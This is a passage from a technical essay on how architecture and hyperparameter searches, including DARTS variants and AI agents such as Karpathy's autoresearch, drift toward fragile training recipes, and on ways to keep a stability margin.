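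An outer loop that drifts toward sharp regions would produce this pattern, but so could the inner loop. Chen and Hsieh note that the network weights, which also change throughout the search, end up working for almost no mixture except the current one. The loss would then become more sensitive to the architecture weights even if the architecture weights hardly changed.

### Why discarding operations does damage

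When DARTS discards the losing candidates, an edge with shares of 60% and 40% jumps to 100% and 0%. Chen and Hsieh estimate the damage with a Taylor expansion. At an optimum the slope is zero, so

loss after the jump ≈ loss before + ½ · (average curvature along the jump) · (length of the jump)²

The squared length of this jump, measured in shares, is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The loss rises by 0.016 if the average curvature is 0.1, and by 0.16 if it is 1. In a full cell, such jumps happen on many edges at once.

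Zela and colleagues measured how much accuracy dropped at this step and found that the drop was never large when outer curvature was low. Chen and Hsieh give an example in which a small change to the architecture weights cut validation accuracy from over 90% to under 10%.

Both measurements keep the trained network weights, but the final architecture trains from scratch and may recover. A large drop therefore shows that the mixed network's score is a poor guide to the architecture extracted from it, but doesn't prove that this architecture is bad.

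### Stopping early and regularizing the inner loop

Zela and colleagues stopped the search when the outer curvature, smoothed over several epochs, had grown by more than a third in five epochs, and used the architecture from before the rise. Waiting for the validation loss to worsen would not have helped, because the loss kept improving. Stopping early lowered the average test error in all twelve combinations of search space and dataset. In the space with the noise operation, the error fell from 6.95% to 4.17% on CIFAR-10, but only from 24.8% to 23.9% on CIFAR-100, a drop smaller than the spread between runs.

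They also regularized the inner loop more strongly during the search, for example by randomly dropping paths through the network. These are averages over three seeds on CIFAR-10, calculated from their results for individual runs:

| Candidates on each edge | Maximum drop probability | Accuracy of mixed network | Outer curvature | Test accuracy of final architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution or noise | 0 | 86.5% | 0.39 | 93.1% |
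| Convolution or noise | 0.2 | 81.8% | 0.07 | 96.0% |
| Convolution or noise | 0.6 | 74.6% | 0.06 | 96.5% |
| Convolution or skip | 0 | 88.4% | 0.45 | 95.6% |
| Convolution or skip | 0.2 | 85.2% | 0.21 | 95.6% |
| Convolution or skip | 0.4 | 82.6% | 0.33 | 96.4% |

With the noise operation, regularization cut the outer curvature to about a sixth and raised test accuracy by three points. It also made the mixed network less accurate, so tuning the drop probability on that network's score would have set it to zero.

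The results with skip connections fit the curvature explanation less well. Halving the curvature left test accuracy unchanged, and accuracy then improved as the curvature went back up. Regularization probably also helps in ways other than lowering curvature.

The researchers saw a similar benefit when they searched for networks that estimate depth from pairs of images. Stronger data augmentation cut the final test error from 3.83 to 2.33, while the mixed network's error rose from 4.49 to 7.45. They could not compute the Hessian for these networks, so this result is evidence that regularization helps but not that curvature explains why.

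Zela and colleagues recommend running four searches with different amounts of regularization and keeping the best architecture after a short training run. In the original DARTS search space, this procedure made no real difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset for which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the test error from 20.6% to 18.0%. The default DARTS settings were therefore somewhat fragile, since they worked less well when only the dataset changed.

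### Good architectures despite high curvature

Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, describe NoisyDARTS, a variant of DARTS that adds random noise to the output of skip connections during the search. In seven searches on CIFAR-10, the outer curvature kept growing, much as it does in DARTS, yet the final architectures averaged 97.35% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for DARTS. Architectures taken from the points where Zela and colleagues' rule would have stopped the search averaged only 97.02%.

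They also tested nine architectures from one of the smaller spaces. The most accurate, at 97.47%, came from the search with the highest outer curvature, 0.418. In the same space, one of Zela and colleagues' DARTS runs had a curvature of 0.496 and an accuracy of 94.70%.

Some good architectures therefore have high outer curvature, and a rule that rejects high curvature would reject them. The correlation of 0.867 is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the 24 architectures came from both ordinary and regularized searches, and regularization could have lowered the curvature and improved the architectures separately.

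NoisyDARTS doesn't refute the claim that a flat optimum makes the final jump safer. Chu and Zhang argue that curvature at a single point can't describe the wider neighborhood, and the Taylor formula supports this because it uses the average curvature along the whole jump. Chen and Hsieh's experiments include a similar exception in a method called GDAS, where curvature grew fastest but the architectures did not deteriorate. However, the GDAS search settled too early on mediocre architectures.

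Skip connections offer another explanation for the failures. They make a deep network easier to train, so the mixed network benefits from giving them large shares whether or not they are useful in the final architecture. *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a separate skip connection to every edge and gradually faded it out during the search, so that the candidate skip connection was no longer needed to make training easier. In the original search space, this lowered the test error on CIFAR-100 from 20.6% to 17.5% without monitoring curvature. But skip connections can't fully explain the failures, because DARTS also fails in the space that offers only convolutions and noise.

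Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, attribute much of the failure to the rule that keeps the candidate with the largest share. They trained the mixed network as before, then removed each candidate in turn, kept the one whose removal reduced accuracy the most, and briefly retrained the network after each decision. On CIFAR-10, this cut the test error in the noise space from 7.20% to 2.64%.

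The error was just as low, at 2.58%, when they held all the shares equal throughout the search, which left no outer loop to drift. Much of the failure therefore came from how DARTS selected the final architecture, not from drift in the outer loop.

### Perturbed searches and later work

Chen and Hsieh's remedy, SmoothDARTS, changes the architecture weights slightly whenever the inner loop takes a step. The network weights then have to work for a range of mixtures. One version makes random changes of up to ε in each architecture weight, which on average adds roughly this penalty to the loss:

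ε²/6 × sum of the outer curvatures in all directions

A second version uses the most damaging change it can find within a limit. Both versions kept the outer curvature low throughout the search. In the noise space on CIFAR-10, the random version cut the test error from 7.20% to 2.93%, and the second cut it to 2.87%. The random version takes about as long as DARTS, and the second takes two to three times as long.

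Researchers kept using outer curvature as a warning sign after the NoisyDARTS result. For example, *Efficient Architecture Search via Bi-level Data Pruning* (2023) credits its method's success partly to preventing that curvature from rising. New DARTS variants also continue to appear, and *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (2026) names eight recent ones.

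Some newer work avoids training both sets of weights together. *DASH* (2026) describes a search that selects which layers of a model use full attention and which use a linear form that needs less compute. The search freezes the network weights and adjusts only the architecture weights. In the paper's experiments, updating both brought no consistent improvement.

### Outer curvature and sharpness

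Outer curvature in DARTS differs from sharpness, and also from the curvature that would show whether a recipe is fragile:

| Quantity | What changes | What happens to the network weights | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Network weights | They are what changes | Local stability threshold for the learning rate |
| Outer curvature in DARTS | Architecture weights | They stay fixed | Damage from changing the architecture without retraining |
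| Outer curvature with retraining | Recipe | A new run trains them for each recipe | Damage from using a slightly different recipe |

A small example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a network has one weight w, its recipe has one setting r, and

loss = ½ · 100 · (w − r)² + ½ · r²

The sharpness is 100, and the best values of w and r are both zero. Changing r to 0.1 while w stays at zero raises the loss by 0.505, so the outer curvature is 101. But if training can adjust w to match, the loss rises by only 0.005, and the curvature is 1. The recipe looks very sensitive by the DARTS measure, but rerunning it with a slightly different setting would barely change the loss.

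The curvature Kalra and Barkeshli fitted around the best learning rate includes the effect of retraining, so it is more directly relevant to fragile recipes. Zela and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of ordinary hyperparameter tuning, which found sharper regions around settings that overfit the validation data.

In *μDARTS*, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2021) found that their method gave lower outer curvature during the search, and lower curvature of the training loss in the final network, than standard DARTS. But the method adds penalties to both the validation loss and the training loss, so the experiment can't show whether a flatter outer optimum leads to lower sharpness in the network.

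## AI agents that rewrite training code

An AI agent that edits the training script can change anything in a recipe, from the learning rate to the code that computes attention. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that runs this kind of search on a single GPU. It starts from a script that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters, taken from Karpathy's nanochat project. The agent then repeats a short loop, which VentureBeat describes:

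1. Read the script and think of a change that might help.
2. Edit the script.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
4. Keep the change if the validation score improved, and otherwise undo it.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text. As Garry's List points out, this measure doesn't depend on vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still compare scores fairly. In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the score improved from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

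The five-minute limit favors recipes that fit in more training steps. Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026) logs another run of the same program. The first change the agent kept was a higher learning rate for the weight matrices, which lowered the score from 1.1186 to 1.0776. It then halved the batch size twice, which lowered the score to 1.0472. Since a faster GPU also fits in more steps, the search tailors the recipe to one machine and one time limit, and the result may not be the best recipe elsewhere.

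### A new seed counted as an improvement

In the public version of autoresearch, the agent decides whether to keep a change after a single run. The repository's chart shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. A commenter on Hacker News noticed that the last of the 15 was "random seed 42 -> 137". Changing the seed swaps one set of random choices for another that happened to score better, without improving the recipe.

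The agent had kept both seed 137 and a 5% warm-up, but neither improved the score in a later session. In its report on that session, the agent wrote that "these things are fragile." Seed 137 didn't help in Sundial's run either, where differences between the rented GPUs explained most of the variation in scores.

Using the same seed for all the other experiments doesn't remove the luck. An edit that slightly alters the first few steps sends the run along a different path, which may end a little better or worse by chance. Suppose five of the 83 edits brought large gains, evenly spread through the search, and the other 78 made no real difference. The loop would still keep about 13 of those 78 on average, because after each real gain the score to beat comes from a single run. Many edits hurt, so the actual number of lucky changes was probably lower, but the 15 changes the loop kept can't all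 be counted as improvements.

Two of the changes the agent kept raised learning rates, which on its own moves a recipe closer to the point where training diverges. The agent also added warm-up, which the original script lacked and which makes divergence less likely. The chart doesn't show whether the original learning rates were too low, or how far the agent could have raised them before runs failed.

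### Twenty changes on a larger model

The best-known result comes from a longer, two-day run in which the agent tried about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

According to Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a private version of autoresearch ran the search on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then moved the changes to a 24-layer one. The leaderboard measures how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

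| | Before the agent's changes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | 7 | 5 |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Average CORE score | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation bits per byte | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |
| Training time | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |

The new recipe did slightly better on validation loss and clearly better on CORE, with 8% less data. Luck is unlikely to explain the CORE gain. The seven earlier runs had a standard deviation of about 0.005 on CORE, and if the new recipe varies as much, the two averages are about four standard errors apart. Overfitting to the validation data alone is also unlikely to explain a gain this large, because autoresearch optimizes bits per byte rather than CORE.

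The 20 changes also helped a model twice as deep, which is evidence against the view that such searches mostly find fragile recipes. If the changes had scored well only by luck, they would not have helped the deeper model. If together they had left training close to unstable, the problem would probably have appeared in the deeper model, since Zhang and colleagues found that extra depth makes divergence on noisy data much more common. A setting that people had tuned by hand transferred less smoothly. The project's batch size, chosen at 12 layers, was half what a 26-layer model needed, and Karpathy replaced it with a rule that adjusts the batch size to the depth.

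The check could still miss some kinds of fragility. Five successful runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The five runs also used an identical command, so the differences between them presumably came from small variations in the computation and not from new initial weights or a new data order. Data order does affect the results, and Karpathy found that the default order is among the unluckier ones. Because the leaderboard reports only the combined effect of the changes, a few large gains could also hide changes that do nothing or add risk.

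METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counts the nanochat speed-up among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". That seems fair for one success on one project, though Karpathy checked it more thoroughly than some of the earlier human records were checked. The first two entries on the leaderboard each report one run, and those runs beat GPT-2 by 0.002 or less. The recipe that the agent's changes replaced was run seven times, and three of those runs fell short of GPT-2.

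### Agents and classical tuners on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turned autoresearch into a controlled comparison of nine search methods. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including model depth, batch size, four learning rates, weight decay and warm-up length. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and ran each search with three seeds.

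Four of the methods were classical: random search, CMA-ES, SMAC, and TPE, which models where good and bad settings lie and proposes new settings similar to the good ones. Two were versions of LLAMBO, a Bayesian search in which a language model predicts the scores. Two were agents in Karpathy's style, one limited to the 14 settings and one able to rewrite the script. The ninth, Centaur, was the researchers' own design. It runs CMA-ES but gives a language model access to its internal state and lets the model override its proposal in 30% of trials.

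The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated some of them with stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The starting recipe scored about 0.991, and lower is better:

| Method | Best score, average of three searches | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
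| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

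Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents don't beat classical tuners, even with frontier models. But the agent that edits code with Opus 4.6 differed from TPE, a classical tuner, by only 0.0002. That is about a tenth of the spread between repeated searches, so I would call it a tie.

 Anthropic has also since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the ranking may already be out of date.

How the researchers scored failures matters more to the question of fragility than the ranking does. They gave every failed trial a score of 100, while working recipes scored about 1. This strongly pushes an outer loop away from the boundary where trials fail. But in this experiment that boundary is a memory limit, since the recorded failures are models too large for the 80 gigabytes the researchers allowed.

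A search can learn to avoid running out of memory much more easily than it can learn to avoid divergence. Memory failures happen within 30 seconds, so each wastes at most a tenth of the usual trial time. They also depend on the settings and hardly at all on the seed, so one trial is normally enough to reveal them. A recipe that diverges for one seed in ten, by contrast, would usually pass its only trial and never receive the score of 100. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid running out of memory, failing in 11% and 16% of trials, compared with 56% for random search. A recipe just inside the memory limit is fragile only in that it may not run on a smaller GPU.

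Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than searching widely, but their results only loosely support this. SMAC came close to the best classical method despite failing in 36% of trials, while the agent limited to 14 settings almost never failed but finished last. That agent made tiny changes to the starting recipe and barely improved on it. In the thread started by simonpure, Karpathy similarly described the models as "cagy" and "scared" when a problem is too open-ended. Such caution would slow both the search and any drift toward instability.

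Code-editing agents with stronger models failed less often. The failure rate was 19% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, 12% with Qwen3.5-27B, and 3% to 5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. The agents' instructions warned them about memory and told them to prefer simple changes, but didn't mention seeds or stability. It would be interesting to know whether a warning about divergence has a similar effect.

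Ferreira and colleagues don't list the learning rates of the winning recipes, but they give one example from a Centaur search. CMA-ES proposed 0.208 for one of the four learning rates, and the language model raised it to 0.3, closer to where the good recipes clustered. The starting recipe used 0.5, so the search had moved this rate down, away from instability, but one setting from one search is very little evidence.

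### Recipes that press against their limits

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave each agent one part of the recipe, such as the architecture or the optimizer, and let all of them read a shared record of earlier trials. The agents worked on three tasks:

- In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge, the aim is the lowest bits per byte from a model that trains in ten minutes on eight GPUs and fits into 16 megabytes with its code.
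- In NanoChat-D12, it is the highest CORE score from a 12-layer nanochat model within a fixed time.
- In Airbench96, it is the shortest training time that still reaches 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials. Another 592 ran properly but brought no improvement, and the remaining 560, nearly half of the total, crashed or broke one of the limits.

The Parameter Golf search came very close to those limits. A late version of the recipe used 15,995,930 of the 16,000,000 bytes allowed, and its evaluation ran close to the ten-minute maximum. Agents that could not see the results of earlier trials exceeded the evaluation limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19.0% for agents that could. This is what one would expect when using more of an allowance improves the result and there is no penalty until the limit is exceeded. The same reasoning predicts drift toward the divergence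 boundary, but the analogy is imperfect because a file 4,070 bytes under the limit will be legal every time, whereas a recipe just inside the divergence boundary may fail with the next seed.

The same search also accepted very small gains. The score fell from 1.072251 at trial 596 to 1.072246 at trial 746 and 1.072210 at trial 750. Another entry in the challenge, *Record* (2026), reports a standard deviation of 0.0007 across five seeds, about 140 times the first of these gains and 20 times the second. The 36 kept changes together lowered the score by 0.0088, an average of 0.00024 each, or about a third of that standard deviation.

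The challenge's own rules are much stricter. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a new record must beat the previous one by roughly 0.0072 bits per byte, with enough runs to show that chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. The search's total gain is larger than this, so it probably found a real improvement, but the differences behind its individual decisions were often too small to distinguish from chance.

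On NanoChat-D12, the CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244, mostly because faster code left time to train on more data, a reason unrelated to stability. One agent found that the attention code was slow and rewrote it, and others used the time saved to raise the target from 12 training tokens per parameter to 130. The last change kept, a small addition to the output layer, raised the score by 0.0003, far less than the difference of up to 0.0165 between identical runs of the larger nanochat model.

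Airbench96 is the closest match to the hypothesis. The agents cut training time by 4.6%, partly by removing unnecessary validation. They also shortened the run, raised the learning rate and made the warm-up faster. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter warm-up both reduce the stability margin, according to the rule that Xie and colleagues fitted to language models.

But this task also penalizes failure more reliably than the others. Its protocol uses ten seeds and requires an average accuracy of 96%. If one of the ten runs diverged and ended at chance level, the average would drop to about 87% and the evaluator would reject the recipe. A recipe that fails a few percent of the time could still pass, since ten successful runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

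### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam videos

A search gains less from pushing learning rates toward the limit of stability if most of the available improvement comes from the architecture. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two agents spent 27 days building models to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. In the experiments after the last bug fix, architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings explained 6%.

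These figures don't show what makes one recipe the best. The 94% includes the difference between good architectures and very poor ones, which the agents could rule out early. The 100 best experiments all used the same pretrained video network to extract features, so the choice among them depended on the rest of the recipe.

That choice was also noisy. The validation set held about 150 videos, a tenth of the 1,500 total, and the two best recipes differed by 0.004 in average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 1. On a second collision dataset, a different pretrained network performed best. I would not rely on the paper's exact scores, because they are hard to reconcile with each other. It gives the best result of the whole search as 0.9245 but elsewhere reports 0.985 after only 50 experiments.

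When a run crashed, ran out of memory or produced a loss of NaN ("not a number", a common sign of divergence), a language model in the system read the error and patched the code. It made 64 repairs, 52 of which worked at the first attempt. A patch may remove the cause of the instability, or it may only let the run finish and so hide a failure from the search, as the rollbacks in the K2 runs could.

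### Which finished recipes anyone has tested again

The studies differ in how many runs stood behind each decision and in what happened to the recipe afterwards:

| Search | Runs behind each decision | Finished recipe run again | Larger model or new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, public version | One | Two kept changes did not help in a later session | None reported |
| Autoresearch, 700 experiments | Not published | Five identical runs | Worked at 24 layers instead of 12 |
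| Ferreira and colleagues | One | None reported | None reported |
| Ning and colleagues, Parameter Golf | Apparently one | None reported | None reported |
| Ning and colleagues, Airbench96 | Ten seeds | None reported | None reported |
| Li | One | None reported | A different network won on a second dataset |

The agent studies provide good evidence that searches accept lucky changes, and one good example of a recipe that transferred. None of them reports raising a finished recipe's learning rate until runs failed, so they don't show how far any recipe was from instability.

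That measurement would take little compute with Autoresearch, which saves every kept change as a separate version of the script. A researcher could take each of the 15 versions in the public run and multiply all its learning rates by, say, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With three seeds at each multiple, this would take 225 five-minute runs, or about 19 hours on one GPU, which is less GPU time than Ferreira and colleagues used for a single search. The hypothesis predicts that later versions would fail at smaller multiples than earlier ones, and that this decline would continue after the learning rates had reached sensible values.

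## How to make a search prefer recipes with a stability margin

If a search's score doesn't reward a stability margin, the search will leave one only by accident. Control engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. A controller reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator to keep a system steady, and engineers often designed controllers by minimizing a weighted sum of squared error and squared control effort. When the controller could measure the system's state exactly, this method guaranteed that the system would stay stable even if the actuator responded only a little more than half as strongly as expected, or far more strongly. But most real controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the method then guarantees no margin at all.

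Doyle's counterexample has only two state variables. Let q be the weight on error relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal controller becomes unstable if the actuator's response exceeds the expected strength by more than this fraction:

1 / [(2 + √(4 + q)) · (2 + √(4 + σ))]

When q and σ are both 1, an excess of 5.6% is enough to cause instability. The limit falls to 0.7% when both are 100, and to 0.01% when both are 10,000. Engineers often raised these two values to try to make a controller less sensitive, but in this example raising them makes it more fragile.

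This controller optimizes a score that assumes an exact model of the system, much as the usual formula for tuning a recipe leaves out neighbouring recipes. The parallel is limited because Doyle showed that margins can be tiny, not that they usually are, and because a fixed linear system lacks the self-correction that lets networks train at the edge of stability.

Doyle told designers to test the margin of every design, and suggested giving up some optimality in the state estimator. Robust control later made the margin part of the design problem. The engineer describes a family of systems that might include the real one, then looks for a single controller that stabilizes them all.

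The choice of family matters, because a design can be robust to the disturbances its designer expected and fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle illustrate this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a toy forest on a 32 by 32 grid. A spark lands on one cell, most often near one corner, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold trees afterwards. They added trees one at a time, always where the next tree would raise the expected yield most. Yields rose above 0.9, with small clusters where sparks were common and large ones where sparks were rare.

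But one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks start to fall evenly across the grid, the large clusters burn often. The follow-up, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), found that even a small amount of design produces forests with this weakness. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not realistic, but a recipe search could produce the same weakness. A search that runs every trial on the same hardware, for the same number of steps, does not select for recipes that still work when either changes.

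### Changing the score

The simplest remedy is to average over several seeds and give failed runs a bad score. The worse that score is, the less often a recipe can fail and still beat a stable one. In the earlier example, with failed runs scored as 10, recipe B had a better average than the steady recipe A only if it failed in fewer than about 0.4% of runs. If a failed run scores 100, the limit drops to 0.03%.

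A search can also score each recipe by the average of only its worst runs. If it averages the worst tenth and scores each failure as 10, B wins only if it fails less than 0.04% of the time, which is about the same effect as the penalty of 100. Averaging the worst runs also gives more weight to runs that spike and finish badly without diverging, which a penalty for failure doesn't cover.

Neither change makes rare failures easier to find, and B still scores better on both whenever all of its runs happen to be healthy. A more informative score would need a warning sign that appears more often than failure. One candidate is the number of training steps that recovery software discards, which a search could count against the recipe.

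R and Frochte found that measuring curvature with their line-search probe gave no reliable warning of divergence during training. Curvature rose as much in healthy runs at the edge of stability as it did before a failure, and the failures they could induce came too abruptly to react to.

### Testing the neighbours

A few runs at a higher learning rate can reveal a small stability margin that many runs at the chosen rate would not reveal. A search can account for this margin by training each recipe with slightly different settings and scoring it by the average or worst result.

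On the earlier quadratic, with curvatures from 1 to 100, the fastest learning rate was 0.0198, or 99% of the local stability threshold. Now suppose the search scores each rate by the slowest progress at any rate within 10% of it. The choice of 0.0198 does very badly, because training diverges at 0.0218. The new best rate is

2 / (0.9 × 1 + 1.1 × 100) ≈ 0.0180

This is 90% of the threshold, which costs about 10% more training.

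A search that already repeats each recipe with several seeds can add random changes without extra compute by giving each repeat a slightly different learning rate. Looking for the most damaging change takes more compute, as it did in Chen and Hsieh's SmoothDARTS.

Bayesian search can estimate how a recipe's neighbours would perform without training them. It can average its statistical model's predictions over a small region around each recipe and choose a recipe in the middle of a good region. But these models usually assume that the score changes smoothly, so they can miss a sudden drop in quality between two trials, particularly if the search has discarded its failed runs.

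Testing every setting in both directions would take 28 extra runs for a recipe with 14 settings, which is too many to do for every candidate. Raising the learning rate is the obvious first test, since the loss curve is steepest in that direction. Google's *FAQ* on tuning neural networks describes a short version, in which the model is trained for about 500 steps at twice the best learning rate and evaluated after every step. This adds 5% to the training steps of a 10,000-step recipe.

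That check is meant to catch early instability, and it can miss late failures. R and Frochte trained GPT-2 models for 10,000 steps with the learning rate capped at half the probe's first reading. The capped runs still diverged, some at step 6 and one as late as step 5,130.

### Backing off from the boundary

Another remedy is to find the highest learning rate that works and use a fixed fraction of it. Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, do this in topology optimization, which decides where to put material in a structure such as a beam. Their inner loop improves the design and their outer loop tunes the settings, including the inner loop's learning rate. They choose the starting rate as follows:

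1. Pick up to 20 candidate rates between 10⁻⁸ and 1, each the same multiple of the one before.
2. Starting from the lowest, run the inner loop for one or two steps at each rate.
3. Accept the rate if every step achieves at least half the improvement that the slope predicts, and the loss changes by no more than 0.1% in total.
4. Stop at the first failure, then bisect eight times between that rate and the last one that passed.
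5. Use half of the result.

The procedure takes at most 28 very short trials. It scans upward so that it can't choose a value from an isolated range of successes above the first failure, which would be a real risk when the boundary is jagged.

The margin may be larger than the factor of two suggests. On a quadratic loss, a step that achieves half its predicted improvement uses half the learning rate at which steps stop lowering the loss. With the factor of two, the final rate is at most a quarter of that limit. The outer loop adjusts the learning rate from then on, so the procedure provides a safe start but doesn't guarantee a lasting margin.

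R and Frochte show why a safety factor needs to be fairly large. They trained an image classifier with Adam for 400 steps at multiples of a reference rate of 0.0399, which was the average step their line search had accepted during a 200-step warm-up:

| Multiple of reference rate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 | Stable |
| 0.6 | Diverged |
| 0.7 | Stable |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 | Diverged |

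A bisection between 0.5 and 0.9 would test 0.7 first. Since 0.7 is stable, the search would settle on a higher rate, even though a rate below it fails. Halving the result would give a rate between 0.35 and 0.4, where every nearby test was stable. A 10% reduction might not be enough.

In a separate test on the same task, they asked for a learning rate of 0.1, at which Adam diverges, and capped it at different fractions of the line search's first reading. That reading was usually 0.0625, which gives these approximate rates:

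| Cap as a fraction of the reading | Learning rate used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 82.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 81.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 79.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 73.5% |
| 1 | 0.0625 | Diverged |

In the language models that Wang and colleagues tested, a stability margin did not reduce performance, because the lowest unstable learning rate was 2.4 to 3 times the best one. Half the lowest unstable rate would still be 1.2 to 1.5 times the best rate.

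Backing off from the measured boundary works only if the measurement is still valid later in the run. In GPT-2 training, the first measurement put the boundary at 0.0625, but runs diverged at 0.04. The repeated tests described earlier lowered the cap to about 0.008, and none of the runs diverged.

The 124-million-parameter model still performed poorly in the capped runs, which reached perplexities between about 910 and 1,250, compared with 466 for an ordinary warm-up to a learning rate of 0.001.

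### Moving the boundary

A developer can change the recipe so that higher learning rates become stable, instead of lowering the rate. Google recommends trying warm-up, gradient clipping, a different optimizer and better-placed normalization layers first, and calls lowering the rate a last resort. For clipping, it suggests starting with a limit at the 90th percentile of gradient sizes. If more than half of the updates hit the limit, clipping is in effect lowering the learning rate, so it makes more sense to lower the rate directly.

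These remedies don't prevent every kind of failure. When R and Frochte set Adam's learning rate to 0.1 on three image tasks and one text task, clipping prevented none of the divergences. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so clipping the first gradients hardly changes the steps. A 200-step warm-up did better. On CIFAR-10, it made a rate of 0.1 usable with all five seeds, but at a rate of 1, three seeds diverged and the other two learned nothing.

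In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) moved the stability boundary by changing the network's depth during training. They first trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers at a peak learning rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly. In the two deeper models, the preconditioned sharpness rose rapidly during learning-rate warmup, and training diverged.

Their remedy, architecture warm-up, takes no extra training runs. It keeps half of the layers switched off, passing their input on unchanged, until the learning rate finishes its 2,000-step warm-up. The researchers then switch these layers on in four groups, 500 steps apart, while the learning rate is falling and the local stability threshold is rising.

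They compared it with three other ways of stabilizing the attention layers or their outputs, using 16-layer models with a billion parameters. These are the perplexities on three text datasets, where lower is better:

| Method | FineWeb | DCLM | OLMo-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added stabilizer | Diverged | 165.62 | Diverged |
| QK-Norm | 49.88 | 61.57 | Diverged |
| QK-Clip | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
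| Softcap | 51.41 | 43.38 | Diverged |
| Architecture warm-up | 25.02 | 22.64 | 18.54 |

This comparison deliberately used a high learning rate, 20 times the 0.0004 that the researchers describe as standard for such models. The results show that architecture warm-up widens the range of usable rates, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned ordinary recipe. At the standard rate, convergence was about the same when architecture warm-up replaced learning-rate warm-up.

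It is also unclear how the switched-off layers start learning. Ramasinghe and colleagues describe setting all the weights in such a layer to zero, except those used for normalization, and training from there. But in a layer without bias terms, the gradient of each zero matrix is multiplied by another zero, so these gradients vanish and the layer can't start learning. Either the implementation differs from this description, for example by adding a little noise, or the stable runs were effectively training a network of half the depth. The 8-layer model was already stable at this learning rate, so comparing its perplexity with that of the stable runs would help show which explanation is right.

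### Whether a search uses up the extra room

If the stable range widens, a search that scores only the final loss may raise the learning rate until the margin is as thin as before. Google recommends a similar approach to warm-up, in which developers find the rate at which training becomes unstable, then look for the shortest warm-up that allows a peak at least ten times higher. An automated search that followed this advice would use up the added stability both by raising the peak and by shortening the warm-up.

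R and Frochte saw a similar effect when they let a controller adjust the learning rate during training. It lowered the rate if the line-search reading fell below half its starting value and raised it if the reading recovered. On CIFAR-10, with a requested rate of 0.1, the initial cap was about 0.016, but the controller raised the rate back to 0.1 and kept it there without any run diverging. With a requested rate of 1, two of five seeds diverged and the rest averaged 23% accuracy. A fixed cap prevented every divergence at both rates.

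A second controller, which moved the learning rate toward the latest curvature reading, diverged with all five seeds on a text task. Adam without the controller reached 90% accuracy on that task from the same starting rate. Both controllers followed curvature readings rather than a score, so these results are only indirect evidence of how an outer search loop would behave.

Other evidence suggests that a search will sometimes stop short of the stability limit. In the table of capped learning rates above, accuracy began to fall at rates well below those that made training diverge, so a search scored on accuracy would not favor higher rates. Haas and colleagues also found image classifiers in which the gap between the best learning rate and the largest stable one widened as the networks grew.

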